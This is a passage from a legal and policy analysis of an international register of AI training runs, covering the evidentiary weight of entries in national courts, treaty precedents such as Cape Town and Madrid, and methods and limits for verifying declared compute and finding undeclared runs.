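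A voluntary register also does nothing about a developer that wants to hide a run, because the developer can simply stay out of it. The same developer would try to evade a mandatory register, but an authority that discovered the run could then act on the breach. Countries that preferred a voluntary register could regain some of that power by allowing only models with registered training runs to be sold. This rule would apply to any foreign developer that wanted to sell there, but not to one that trained a model only for its own use.

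## How an international entry would count in national courts and agencies

Although a treaty binds a state, the state's judges and officials apply its own law. A government would therefore need a national law to bar companies from selling models with unregistered training runs, and it may need one to give a register entry any weight in court.

In the earlier safety-plan case, a regulator sued the developer of the example run under a statute that applies above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the regulator is American and the run took place abroad. A certified copy of the register entry can settle the size of the run only if the treaty has effect in US law, the judge admits the document, and the developer fails to rebut it.

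### From treaty to national law

The leading US case on whether international obligations bind domestic courts is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum bound Texas. A treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the United States ratified it on that basis. Congress passed no such statute, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, in August 2008.

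*Medellín* turned largely on the phrase "undertakes to comply," which is what each UN member does with respect to ICJ decisions in its own cases. The court read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. Under the 1989 Film Register Treaty, the closest model for a register whose entries count as evidence, each state likewise "undertakes to recognize" that recorded statements are true until someone proves otherwise. A US court would probably read that as a promise of legislation too. The model clause for a mandatory evidentiary register, under which courts "shall treat" an entry as prima facie evidence, has a better chance of applying directly, though the Senate could consent to the treaty on condition that it is not self-executing. A criminal penalty for failing to report would need a statute either way, and under *Medellín* the president could not supply the missing law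 by memorandum.

The court also relied on an earlier ruling that a country's own procedural rules govern how it carries out a treaty unless the treaty clearly and expressly provides otherwise. A promise to give entries "appropriate weight" would therefore not change US evidence law.

In the European Union, international agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. A party can rely on a clause directly in court only if the clause is clear, precise and unconditional and the nature of the agreement allows it. The EU's Court of Justice has generally not let parties rely on WTO agreements in this way. A regulation would be a safer way to give entries evidentiary weight. The EU's 2012 regulation on inheritance is a precedent. It created a certificate that heirs can use in other participating member states, whose authorities presume it to be accurate. The authority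 that issues the certificate must first verify the heir's claims, a check that a self-reported FLOP total would not have gone through.

The Netherlands applies some treaties without an implementing statute. Under its constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone take effect once published, and they override conflicting statutes. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court used a clause in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention to strike down a smoking exemption for small cafés. A Dutch judge could apply "shall treat an entry as prima facie evidence" in the same way if parliament had approved the treaty. The judge would have to translate the phrase into a Dutch category, and the nearest is "compelling evidence", which a judge must accept as true unless the other side offers counter-evidence. The developer would only need to raise enough doubt about the entry, not prove that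 its run was smaller.

States that legislate can alter a rule as they adopt it. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 set up an international registry of lenders' and lessors' claims over aircraft. South Africa attached the convention's text to its *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act, 2007*, so its courts read the original words, "prima facie proof". Ireland's *International Interests in Mobile Equipment (Cape Town Convention) Bill 2005* proposed to give the convention the force of law and have courts take judicial notice of it, accepting its text without proof. In the United Kingdom, a registry certificate is evidence of the facts in it "unless the contrary is proved". This wording puts the burden of persuasion on the challenger more clearly than "prima facie proof" does, so courts applying the same article could decide an evenly balanced case differently.

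### Getting the entry admitted

A US judge will not admit a document as evidence until someone shows that it is authentic. Federal Rule of Evidence 902 lists documents that need no witness to authenticate them, including certified copies of American public records and properly certified foreign ones. An international registry belongs to no country, so its certificate may fit neither category. Congress could easily solve this by statute, because the rule also accepts any document that a federal statute declares prima facie genuine. A treaty can also help. The Madrid Protocol, which lets companies register trademarks in many countries through one filing, exempts extracts from its register from legalisation, the process in which a series of officials certify a foreign document.

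The rule against hearsay is harder to satisfy. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(8) makes an exception for records of a public office's own activities and of matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report, unless the opponent shows that the source is untrustworthy. A court might not consider an international registry a public office, which is another point for the implementing statute to address. Even if the registry qualifies, the official who passed on the information must have first-hand knowledge of it, according to *§ 33.12 Public Records*, a chapter of a US evidence treatise. The exception would therefore cover the example run's filing date but not its compute figure of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

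A regulator can avoid the hearsay problem when it uses an entry against the developer that supplied the figure, because US law does not treat a party's own statement as hearsay when its opponent offers it. A developer that offers its own entry to show that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP would need a separate exception, such as the one for routine business records. US evidence law therefore limits how far a developer can benefit from its own unverified total. A statute that made every entry prima facie evidence, whoever offered it, would remove that limit.

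A regulator may also want to prove that no entry exists. U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* lets a party use testimony or a certificate that "a diligent search failed to disclose" a public record to show that the record does not exist, or that an event did not happen if the office regularly kept records of such events. *§ 33.13 Absence of Public Records* gives unfiled tax returns and unregistered firearms as typical cases. A missing entry in a mandatory register would be a similar case. If filing were voluntary, the certificate would show only that the developer had not filed.

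Agencies have much more freedom than courts in what evidence they accept. In formal hearings, US federal agencies may accept any relevant document, including hearsay, as long as reliable and substantial evidence supports the decision. The European Commission also has no fixed list of admissible evidence, and the EU courts judge a document mainly by its reliability. A register entry is therefore likely to have its first practical effects in an agency, where the main dispute will be about how much weight it deserves.

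### Weight and rebuttal

Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence "unless a federal statute or these rules provide otherwise". Congress could therefore require the developer to persuade the court that the entry is wrong.

A denial from the developer's lawyer would not rebut the entry, because it is not evidence. Suppose the developer instead produces billing records showing 62 million chip-hours, rather than the 83 million calculated earlier. At the same 40 per cent of theoretical speed, the total would be:

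62 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That total is below the threshold. The regulator's expert replies that the chips ran at 45 per cent, which gives just over 10^26. Under Rule 301, the regulator must still persuade the judge that its expert is right. But the entry remains in evidence even after the presumption no longer applies, and the judge may ask why the developer reported a larger number before the lawsuit.

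State courts would need separate attention. California, whose attorney general enforces SB 53, has two kinds of presumption. One shifts only the burden of producing evidence, and the other shifts the burden of proof. If a treaty clause created a presumption without specifying which kind, a California judge would have to choose.

To rebut an entry, a developer must also be free to hand over its records. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer that filed an over-estimate might be unable to correct it abroad without breaking the law at home. US courts can order parties to produce documents despite such laws, so the developer could face a penalty in one country or the other. A treaty that gives entries evidentiary effect should require each member to let its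 developers export the logs they need to challenge an entry. None of the draft AI treaties discussed so far appears to contain such a clause.

### Treaties that give effect to a registration

Article 24 of the Cape Town Convention is the closest match for a rule on certified entries. A certificate in the prescribed form is "prima facie proof" that the registry issued it and "of the facts recited in it, including the date and time of a registration". The date matters because an earlier registration generally takes priority over a later one. The certificate does not establish who owns the aircraft. UNIDROIT (2006), the intergovernmental body that prepared the convention, states that the registry "is not a title registry". The registry is fully electronic, and the registrar has no duty to check that the other party really consented to a registration. It has operated since 2006, and aircraft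 lenders use it routinely.

The certificate is reliable because its main contents are facts that the registry creates. A treaty that copied Article 24 for training runs would make the certificate prima facie proof of the filing time and of anything else it recited, such as a declared total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Under Article 4 of the Film Register Treaty, a registered statement about a film or the rights in it "shall be considered as true until the contrary is proved". The statement came from the applicant. The registry had no means of knowing whether it was true, and nothing in the treaty's substantive articles required the registry to investigate. The rule did not apply in a country where the statement could not be valid under intellectual property law, or where it contradicted another statement in the register. A state could also declare, on joining, that it would not apply the rule to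 statements that did not concern the exploitation of rights.

The second safeguard would need rewriting for training runs, because a developer that regretted its first entry could cancel that entry's prima facie effect by filing a contradictory one. The safeguard would work sensibly if a data-centre operator filed a higher total than the developer, since neither figure would then have prima facie effect and a court would have to look for better evidence.

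The film register failed within about two years. It opened at Klosterneuburg in Austria in March 1991, and the member states suspended its operation in May 1993. By then it had recorded just under 400 works, all from two countries, according to WIPO's *Matters Concerning the Treaty on the International Registration of Audiovisual Works* (2000). It had spent about 1.66 million Swiss francs more than it earned, or over 4,000 francs for each registered work. WIPO called the register "for all practical purposes" defunct. The list of parties in WIPO's *Treaty on the International Registration of Audiovisual Works (Film Register Treaty)* shows thirteen members and nine signatories that never ratified, among them the United States, Canada and India. Five of the thirteen finished joining after the suspension, so joining a register may be weak evidence of a state's interest in using it.

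WIPO blamed the failure on the small number of members. The treaty's evidentiary rule did not attract enough states or film companies by itself, though it may not have deterred any. A register of training runs that left filing to developers and did not include the United States would start with the same weakness.

WIPO also runs the Madrid Protocol, which dates from June 1989, two months after the film treaty. Companies file tens of thousands of trademark applications a year under the Madrid system, because one filing can replace many. Under Article 4 of WIPO's text, protection in each country the applicant names is at first "the same as if the mark had been deposited direct" with that country's office. If the office sends no refusal within 12 months, or 18 if the country has chosen that limit, protection is the same as if that office had registered the mark.

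The Madrid system also divides the checking among offices. The applicant's home office certifies only that the details match its own files. Each foreign office can then examine the mark under its own law and refuse protection. The protocol lets each country decide what a registration proves, so its members never had to agree on a common presumption.

That approach would suit a register of training runs better than the film treaty's, at least for countries that already have a national filing duty. An entry could count as though the developer had notified each country directly, and each regulator would have a period to object to the figures. The period would have to be short, because if the developer of the example run filed 30 days before starting, a 12-month window would stay open for about eight months after the run ended.

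Article 102 of the UN Charter instead penalizes failure to register. UN members must register their treaties with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible, and a party to an unregistered treaty may not "invoke that treaty or agreement before any organ of the United Nations". The Secretariat does not decide whether a document it registers is a treaty, so registration proves little more than that a state submitted the text. The Charter's penalty is milder than the rule in the Covenant of the League of Nations, under which no treaty was binding until registered.

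The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) shows how narrow the penalty for failing to register a treaty is. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes recording what they had agreed about taking a territorial dispute to the court. Qatar did not apply to register the minutes until the following June, and it sued in July. Bahrain argued that the delay showed even Qatar had not considered them a treaty. The court disagreed, holding that late registration or none at all does not affect an agreement's validity and that the minutes bound both states.

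A similar rule for training runs would leave an unregistered run lawful but stop its developer from relying on the run before the authorities of member states. For instance, a developer that had not registered the example run could not use the run's training records to claim an exemption for models below a threshold. The rule would give developers a reason to register if they needed something from a regulator, but not if they wanted to keep regulators unaware of the run.

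| Treaty | What an entry establishes | Who checks first | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town Convention, Article 24 | Prima facie proof of the registration's facts, including date and time; not ownership | An electronic system checks the form of the filing; no inquiry into whether consent was real | Operating since 2006; in routine use |
| Film Register Treaty, Article 4 | Statements about a film and its rights are true until someone disproves them, with two exceptions | Nobody investigates the applicant's claims | Just under 400 works; suspended in 1993 |
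| Madrid Protocol, Article 4 | Same protection as a national filing, then as a national registration | Home office compares details; foreign offices can examine and refuse | Tens of thousands of applications a year |
| UN Charter, Article 102 | That a state submitted the text; without an entry, parties cannot invoke the treaty before UN organs | Secretariat does not decide whether the text is a treaty | Late registration did not affect validity in *Qatar v. Bahrain* |

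### Using an entry from an information-only register

If the register were for information only, the US regulator in the safety-plan case could still offer the entry as the developer's own statement. But the regulator would lose the presumption, so the judge could find the entry unconvincing even if the developer offered no evidence against it. The judge seems unlikely to do so, because the developer chose and filed the figure itself.

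The lack of legal effect matters more when the defendant is not the party that made the register entry. Suppose a hospital sues the American distributor of the model from the example run and has to prove that training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Because the distributor did not make the entry, it can object that the total is hearsay. The hospital would then have to subpoena the records or find an expert, which would be unnecessary if the register were evidentiary and had an implementing statute. The hospital could still use an inadmissible entry to identify which records to request.

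A rule that an authority "need not consult" the register only relieves it of the duty to search. An official makes no legal error by never opening the register, or by looking up the example run and relying on the entry. But if a party puts the entry into the case file, the official may have to address it. US courts can overturn an agency's decision that ignores an important part of the problem, and the EU's Court of Justice requires the Commission to examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. A company can therefore often get an authority to consider the entry by submitting it.

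If a rule says that an authority "may not use" an entry and an official relies on it anyway, the losing party can have the decision set aside. US law has several such rules. No part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report may be used as evidence in a damages suit over the accident. Another statute protects information that states collect to identify dangerous roads under a federal safety programme. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) the Supreme Court upheld that statute but limited the protection to information gathered for the programme. The same facts could still be used if they came from records that another agency had made for its own purposes.

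The distinction would matter to a developer deciding whether to file voluntarily. Under a "may not use" rule like the road statute, a regulator could not cite the developer's entry for the example run, but it could cite the cloud provider's invoices or the developer's engineering logs. A "need not consult" rule would give the developer no protection.

### Why criminal cases are different

A prima facie rule that is valid in a civil suit can be unconstitutional in an American criminal trial. Federal Rule of Evidence 301 covers only civil cases, and the treatise chapter *§ 5.01 Introduction* notes that the federal rules contain no rule on criminal presumptions. The Constitution sets the limits. In civil cases the Supreme Court has long required little more than a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed, but in a criminal case the prosecution must prove every element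 of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

*Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) shows what that requires. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so purposely or knowingly, as the charge of deliberate homicide required. The judge told the jury that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Supreme Court unanimously held the instruction unconstitutional. Jurors could have taken the presumption as conclusive or thought Sandstrom had to disprove it, and either reading would have relieved the state of its burden of proving intent.

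Suppose Congress made it a crime to knowingly train a model above 10^26 FLOP without a safety plan. At the trial of the developer's chief executive, the judge could tell jurors that they may infer the size of the run from the entry, if the evidence makes that inference reasonable. The judge could not tell them that they must accept the entry's figure of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP unless the executive disproves it. The law also could not presume from the company's filing that the executive knew the total, because that would be a presumption about a state of mind, as in *Sandstrom*.

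MIRI's draft treaty contains an assumption that anyone who breaks its training limits meant to create superintelligence, which raises a stronger form of the same problem. A government could act on that assumption in its diplomacy, but a US prosecutor could not use it to convict anyone of an offence that requires that intent.

Defendants in US criminal cases also have a right to confront witnesses. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that a clerk may certify a copy of an existing record, but it treated a certificate prepared for trial, stating that a search had found no record, as testimony. The amended rule on missing records therefore requires prosecutors to give notice before using such a certificate. If the defendant objects in time, someone from the registry would probably have to testify. Officials of international organisations usually have immunity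 from national courts, so a treaty would need to make registry staff available as witnesses.

European law allows presumptions more readily. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a customs rule that presumed a person carrying smuggled goods to be responsible, but it required states to keep such presumptions within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defence. The EU's Court of Justice applies the presumption of innocence to competition fines, yet it allows the Commission to presume that a parent company controls a wholly owned subsidiary unless the parent proves otherwise. A rebuttable presumption about the size of a training run could probably survive in a case about AI Act fines, especially since the developer has the records needed to rebut it.

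### Refusing to supply the evidence

Under a compulsory register, developers must provide information that an authority may later use to punish them. In the United States, companies cannot object on that ground, because the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. The prosecution may not tell the jury which individual handed over the records, but it can use their contents. The developer of the example run would therefore have to file its entry and hand over its logs, though its engineers could still refuse to testify about their own conduct.

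An individual who trained a model above a banned threshold might have a defence against a charge of failing to register it. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a person could not be punished for failing to register a firearm if registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Few individuals will be able to use that argument, because the example run costs around $170 million.

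EU law gives companies limited protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must supply documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove an infringement, but that the Commission cannot force it to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement. The same rule would probably apply under the AI Act, which lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

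Under *Orkem*, the Commission could require the developer to state how much computation the example run used, but could not require it to explain why it had concealed the run. Questions about dates are harder to classify, because the two-week deadline for notice depends on what the developer knew. When the developer first knew is a question of fact, but if it filed late, its answer may also be the only evidence the Commission still needs to prove the infringement. The Commission could avoid the dispute by asking for the planning documents and working out the date itself.

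In the EU, individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies do. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a person under investigation for insider dealing may stay silent when the answers could lead to penalties of a criminal nature. If a member state made executives personally liable for false entries, the executives could probably rely on the same right, but their company would still have to produce the logs.

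## Whether entries can be checked and undeclared runs found

A court can order a developer to produce its logs, but someone still has to check whether the logs are genuine and whether they cover every run. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. An entry for the example run is correct if the developer performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the dates it gave. A register is complete if it includes every run above the threshold.

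Developers can hide an undeclared run by disguising it in a data centre the authorities already know about or by carrying it out in one that nobody has reported. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will take whichever route is less likely to be detected, so better satellites for finding unreported data centres achieve little if nobody checks what developers run in the known ones.

A presumption that an entry is true requires the register to be accurate but not complete. A register could miss half the world's large runs and still give a court a reliable date for each run it lists. Completeness matters when someone uses the absence of an entry as evidence that no run took place, for example to argue that a country is keeping a promise not to train large models.

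The table lists the main methods of checking. Its last column draws on assessments by Baker and colleagues, by Ansari, and by Scher and Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of a run | That the declared code and data produced the declared model | Code, data and saved copies of the model; machines both sides trust | Not yet against a determined cheat |
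| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computation the chips did | Devices inside the data centre | For coarse measurement only |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices on the links between chips; readable data | No; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Counters and signed records on chips | What each chip computed | Chips that their owner cannot tamper with | Counters exist, but not in a secure form |
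| Cloud providers' records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | The provider's cooperation or a legal order | Yes, for one provider at a time |
| Inspections and chip tracking | Where chips are and how many | Entry to data centres; production and sales records | Inspections could start now; tracking has gaps |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | None from the country observed | Yes, for large sites |
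| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any false or missing entry | Safe contact with staff | Yes, with unknown reliability |

### Testing a declared run

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. To test an entry, a verifier picks a stretch of the run at random, loads the checkpoint saved at its start, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A large difference suggests that the developer misdescribed the run.

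If a verifier divides the example run into 1,000 stretches and repeats ten of them, the check takes 1 per cent of the original computation, or about 3,900 chips for nine days. If the developer has reported only 9 × 10^25 FLOP and falsified a quarter of the stretches to hide the rest, the chance that ten random picks include at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 per cent. If the developer instead fits all the unreported training into a single stretch, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The verifier would therefore also need to repeat the stretches in which the model changed most.

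Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also fabricate checkpoints it never computed, and that verifiers need further tests to catch this. The developer also has to be sure that the machines will not leak its model, and the verifier has to be sure that the developer has not rigged them.

Researchers are looking for checks that take fewer resources. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes running a program beside the training process to produce a record that any outsider can check with few resources. The scheme relies on hash functions to prevent the trainer from forging this record. However, the verifier needs the model's full starting state, and a developer that built on a secret earlier model might refuse to provide it.

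Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, would avoid that disclosure. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a given output, because training is long, often random and far more complex. Researchers are still trying to extend these proofs beyond toy examples.

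A verifier can also measure the hardware from outside. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of undeclared work: the declared computation seems needlessly slow, the chips draw more power than that computation requires, or detailed physical readings from the chips do not match it. If the developer of the example run reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the same 83 million chip-hours, its chips would appear to have run at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed instead of 40.

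An honest but less skilled developer might also reach only 30 per cent, so a slow run proves little by itself. If the verifier assumes that every developer is highly efficient, some honest ones will be unable to account for all their chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such developers reach the assumed speed, but it would then be in the awkward position of assisting companies it may later accuse.

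Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that combines them with network and processor data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. He also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but its designers meant the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to deploy them widely. Existing security features have a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for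 protecting computations.

A much less ambitious check would use the billing records that cloud providers already keep. These show the type of chips, the hours used and often the power and network traffic. An invoice for 83 million chip-hours between April and July would confirm the example run's dates and make its declared total plausible. But a developer that owns its data centres has no such invoice, and nobody routinely combines different providers' records.

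### Finding undeclared runs

In a known data centre, inspectors can look for undeclared runs by elimination. The operator keeps a record of what its chips do, the inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Inspectors must account for about 62 per cent of these to rule out a second run the size of the example run, and about 97 per cent to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs only about 7 million chip-hours.

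Scher and Thiergart propose a way to exclude many chips from this exercise. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but would exchange data with the others too slowly to take part efficiently in a large training run. At the speed assumed for the example run, one group would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the developer's code.

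Hidden data centres are a harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's catalogue included the locations of facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It covered only large sites, so a wider search would find more. Separate data linked 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing which company owns a chip does not always reveal where it is.

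Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, they could carry out 25 copies of the example run at once. They probably do not all belong to one owner, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large hidden run.

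Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW limit comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

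Because of these limits, omissions are harder to find when thresholds are lower. The table's figures are based on the same chips and speed as in the example run, and on about one kilowatt per chip.

| Compute threshold | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power | What a searcher would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | A site far above the satellite limit |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | Conspicuous cooling equipment |
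| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | A site below the satellite limit |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | Cooling like that of an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3 kW | A few chips in one cabinet |

The number of places to search also grows as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records are little help in finding sites near 0.1 MW, because millions of commercial customers in the United States use similar amounts.

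A patient developer can exploit the same limits with a large run. On 10,000 chips, the example run would take about 350 days instead of 90 and draw only 10 MW. The developer could also split the original 39,000 chips among eight sites, each using about 5 MW.

Detection is less certain at every size when an operator deliberately conceals a site, for example by generating its own electricity or building underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues add that a government trying to build one might have to hire one of the few firms with experience, whose staff could reveal the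 project.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than search for buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to a known data centre. If that worked, inspectors looking for hidden capacity would mostly be looking for chips sold before the agreement began. Servers around the world might also locate future chips by timing their replies, since a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies. A register of training runs would not by itself give anyone the power to track chips, so it would need a second agreement with the countries that make them.

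The people involved in hidden runs may be the best source of information about them. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes hardware vendors and cooling technicians among the people inspectors could interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees should regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower's visit would not attract attention. A government could still restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and that team could shrink as AI systems take over more engineering work.

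### What counts as one run

Abandoned trials are only one source of disagreement about a run's total. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and spreading training across reporting boundaries as ways to avoid a threshold.

Reinforcement learning raises the question of whether generating training material counts as training. In this stage, which usually follows the main computation, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Suppose the example model had trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It then writes 8 × 10^12 tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, and the developer trains it on the best quarter of them. Writing the attempts takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10^24. The total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP if only the training counts, which is below a threshold of 10^26,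 and 1.04 × 10^26 if the writing counts too, which is above it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, produces an even wider range. Take a student model with 5 × 10^10 parameters that learns from 10^13 tokens written by the example model:

| What counts toward the student's total | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training the student and writing the tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
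| Both of these and training the larger model | 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP |

The EU's guidelines use the broadest count of computation, which is workable when one company owns both models. A company that copied a rival's model through its public service would not know how much computation the rival had used, and would have a strong reason to leave the copying out of its entry.

Reusing an earlier model creates a similar problem. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, release it, and train it with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP six months later. If the two stages count as separate runs, both fall below 10^26 FLOP, although the final model has had as much training as the model from the example run. If they count as a single run, almost any new version of an old model could need an entry, however small the change.

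Companies can also split a run. One might do the first half of the training and sell the model to another to finish, so that neither performs more than 10^26 FLOP. Or a single developer might rent chips from three cloud providers at once, each of which sees only a third of the run. Baker and colleagues treat chips in different places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them, which covers the developer using three providers but not the two companies.

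Chip counters can also show more computation than an honest entry based on the usual formula. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If the developer of the example run did this throughout, its chips would perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in all, a third more than the formula gives. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the ratio between the operations the chips perform and those the model needs.

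A register could avoid many of these disputes by recording each stage separately and naming the earlier models and companies it builds on. Each country's law could then specify which stages to add up. The presumption would apply to each stage's figure, and courts would decide the total as a question of law.

### The argument that verification is impossible

In September 2026, David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that China had already rejected slowing down and that its commitments on AI, unlike Soviet commitments in the Cold War, would be impossible to verify. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

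The verification research gives this view considerable support. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they examined still need years of research. Ansari warns that by the time secure chips are in wide use, chip-making may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to control. Training runs are also becoming easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in two years a developer could train a model as capable as the example in 90 days with about 4,300 chips instead of 39,000, at a site below the satellite limit. States could restrict the research behind that trend, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, but such an agreement would be far more intrusive than a register.

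Sceptics can also argue that a register with undetected omissions may be worse than none. Honest countries would expose their companies' plans while a dishonest one kept training in secret, and an official-looking list might persuade governments that no other runs existed. *How to Catch a GPU* does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The Associated Press also reported suspicion on both sides. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

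The usual reply is that partial verification may be enough for the largest runs. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 chips over 90 days, or about 79,000 over a year. A project of that size needs a lot of power, equipment and staff, and a state hiding it would have to evade satellites, chip records and informants at once. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold AI below a fixed level of computation indefinitely, but they think verification could still be used to monitor the most advanced systems for long enough to let other countries prepare defences. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

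Sacks is probably right that verification is impossible at a low threshold. Nobody could now verify that a determined state was keeping a promise never to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and research is unlikely to change that soon. "Impossible" is too strong for runs a hundred times larger, although no one has yet tested these methods against deliberate deception by a state.

His argument also concerns governments that hide runs, so it has little bearing on whether companies' declarations are accurate. An American regulator that disputes an American developer's entry can subpoena the logs, the invoices and the engineers. That is much easier than searching China for a hidden data centre, and prima facie effect would matter most in disputes of this kind.

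### How reliable an entry must be

A civil court usually needs only to find a fact more likely than not, but even in a mostly accurate register, the disputed entries may not meet that standard. Imagine a register with 100 entries, ten of them just below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If six of those ten are false and the other 90 entries are true, the register is 94 per cent accurate, but an entry just below the threshold is more likely to be false than true. Regulators and injured people will want to challenge those ten in particular. A drafter should therefore ask how reliable entries are near a threshold, particularly when the error would favour the developer.

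The precision of the check also matters. A check accurate only to within 20 per cent would leave it unclear whether the example run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, as would the EU's 30 per cent margin for estimates. The check would have to be accurate to within about 17 per cent. With a 20 per cent margin, a presumption would be safe only where the entry was above 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP or below about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

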